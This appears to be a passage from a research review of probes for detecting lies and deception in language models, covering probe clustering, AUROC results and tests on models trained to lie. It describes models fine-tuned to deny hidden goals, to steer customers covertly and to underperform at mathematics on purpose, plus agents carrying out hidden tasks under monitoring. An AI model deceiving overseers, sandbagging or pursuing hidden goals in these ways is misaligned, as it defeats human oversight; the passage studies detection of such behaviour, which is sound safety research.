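A single probe can work across many kinds of deception only if something consistent happens inside the model each time it deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this with the interrogation of people, which relies on the stress that lying often causes. A model may have no equivalent of stress. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without a component that represents this tactic, because its search finds each such move separately. Smith and colleagues expect the more reflexive kinds of deception to likewise depend on separate mechanisms.

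Natarajan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They wrote pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for 16 types of deception, and seven control pairs for behavior such as joking and role-play. They trained a probe on each pair for Gemma 2 9B, then correlated the probes' scores across all test replies. The probes formed five clusters.

| Probes in the cluster | Correlation within the cluster |
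|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | Only one probe |
| The seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

These results fit several related constructs better than one. Two probes that correlate at 0.85 share about 72% of their variance, so the probes for evasion, white lies and the rest of their cluster measure largely the same thing. Even the probes for bluffing and concealment, which correlate at 0.53, share only 28%.

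The probes share a model, a layer, a set of factual statements and a training procedure. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the matrix has many traits but only one method, so method variance could raise every correlation. It probably does not fully explain the correlations, since the researchers built the controls in the same way and the controls still formed their own cluster. Noise in the individual probes would lower the correlations and make the types of deception look more distinct than they are.

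Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether each probe was best at detecting its own type of deception. They generated honest and deceptive replies for all 16 types, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for eight of them. Random ranking would have produced about three such matches. But many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and the researchers accept that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

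On ten existing datasets, the standard instruction-pair probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best all-purpose probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The last figure is too favorable, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. But luck doesn't explain all of the differences. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

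Al Zami and colleagues found more evidence that different sets of lies have something in common. One of the directions they built from deceptive and honest characters, without training on any lies, had an average AUROC across five sets of lies of 0.899 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma and 0.762 in Mistral, but only 0.441 in Qwen. The common element may not be deception, though. The researchers also built a direction only from sycophantic characters and their opposites. In Llama, with the denials of hazardous knowledge left out, it transferred between datasets slightly better than the deception direction, at 0.936 against 0.917.

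### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). On models trained to lie, the instruction-pair and follow-up probes lost much of their balanced accuracy, but their AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 respectively to 0.75. Both probes still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two well.

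A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors that model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same types of trained liar. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A reader could recognize most of the false examples as false from the transcript or common knowledge, such as when the model contradicted the result of a tool it had just used. Some of their probes also combined information from many layers and tokens. To score a reply, they often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers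 "Yes" and "No".

They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

| Test | Evidence about the model's belief | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A hint changes the model's answer to an exam question | Without the hint, the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten | Nearly 1 for their most flexible probe on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more |
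| Models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions | The models' training, and a separate model that judged which answers were false | At least 0.98 for all four probes, except on the smallest model |
| Trained liars deny a hidden goal | Fine-tuning gave them the goal | 0.90 to 0.997 for five of the eight liars, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the others |

The political test is the weakest evidence about belief, because the true and false answers are worded differently and a probe could respond to the official phrasing. In the hidden-goal test, the researchers compared a liar's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it did not have. A probe might separate the two by detecting that the question concerned a topic from the liar's training.

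One of the eight lying models helps rule out the possibility that the probe responds only to the topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the corresponding denials to free users. A probe that responded only to the topic should have flagged both. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal while it is serving free users. If so, the probe classified the denials to free users correctly under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, but missed lies under a definition that counts beliefs held in any context.

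They give a similar explanation for the score of 0.63, which came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics. They argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. If every miss counted as a missing belief, a probe could never be wrong, but in this case they also collected new evidence. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior.

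The model's answer probabilities detected lies about as well as the probe did. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that a model would admit to a falsehood with the probability that it would deny it. The median AUROC across the eight liars was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. The similar scores suggest both methods detect something real, but the probe adds little here if a developer can already see these probabilities. As in the earlier study, the researchers kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed, so the hidden-goal results may not apply to lies a model tells without reasoning about them in words.

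Follow-up questions also help detect deception that involves no false statement. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, but it could miss someone who misleads using only true statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden one. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and used probes to score the answer "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. These agents were following instructions, so the experiment does not show how well the probe would detect an agent that deceived people to pursue its own goals.

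The probes therefore generalized from falsehoods that a reader could recognize to ones that depend on what the model believes, at least in larger models and in lying models built from a single base model. "Knowing-falsehood probe" fits this evidence better than "deception probe". *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that even a good probe for knowing deceit may not respond to a model that sincerely holds a harmful belief.
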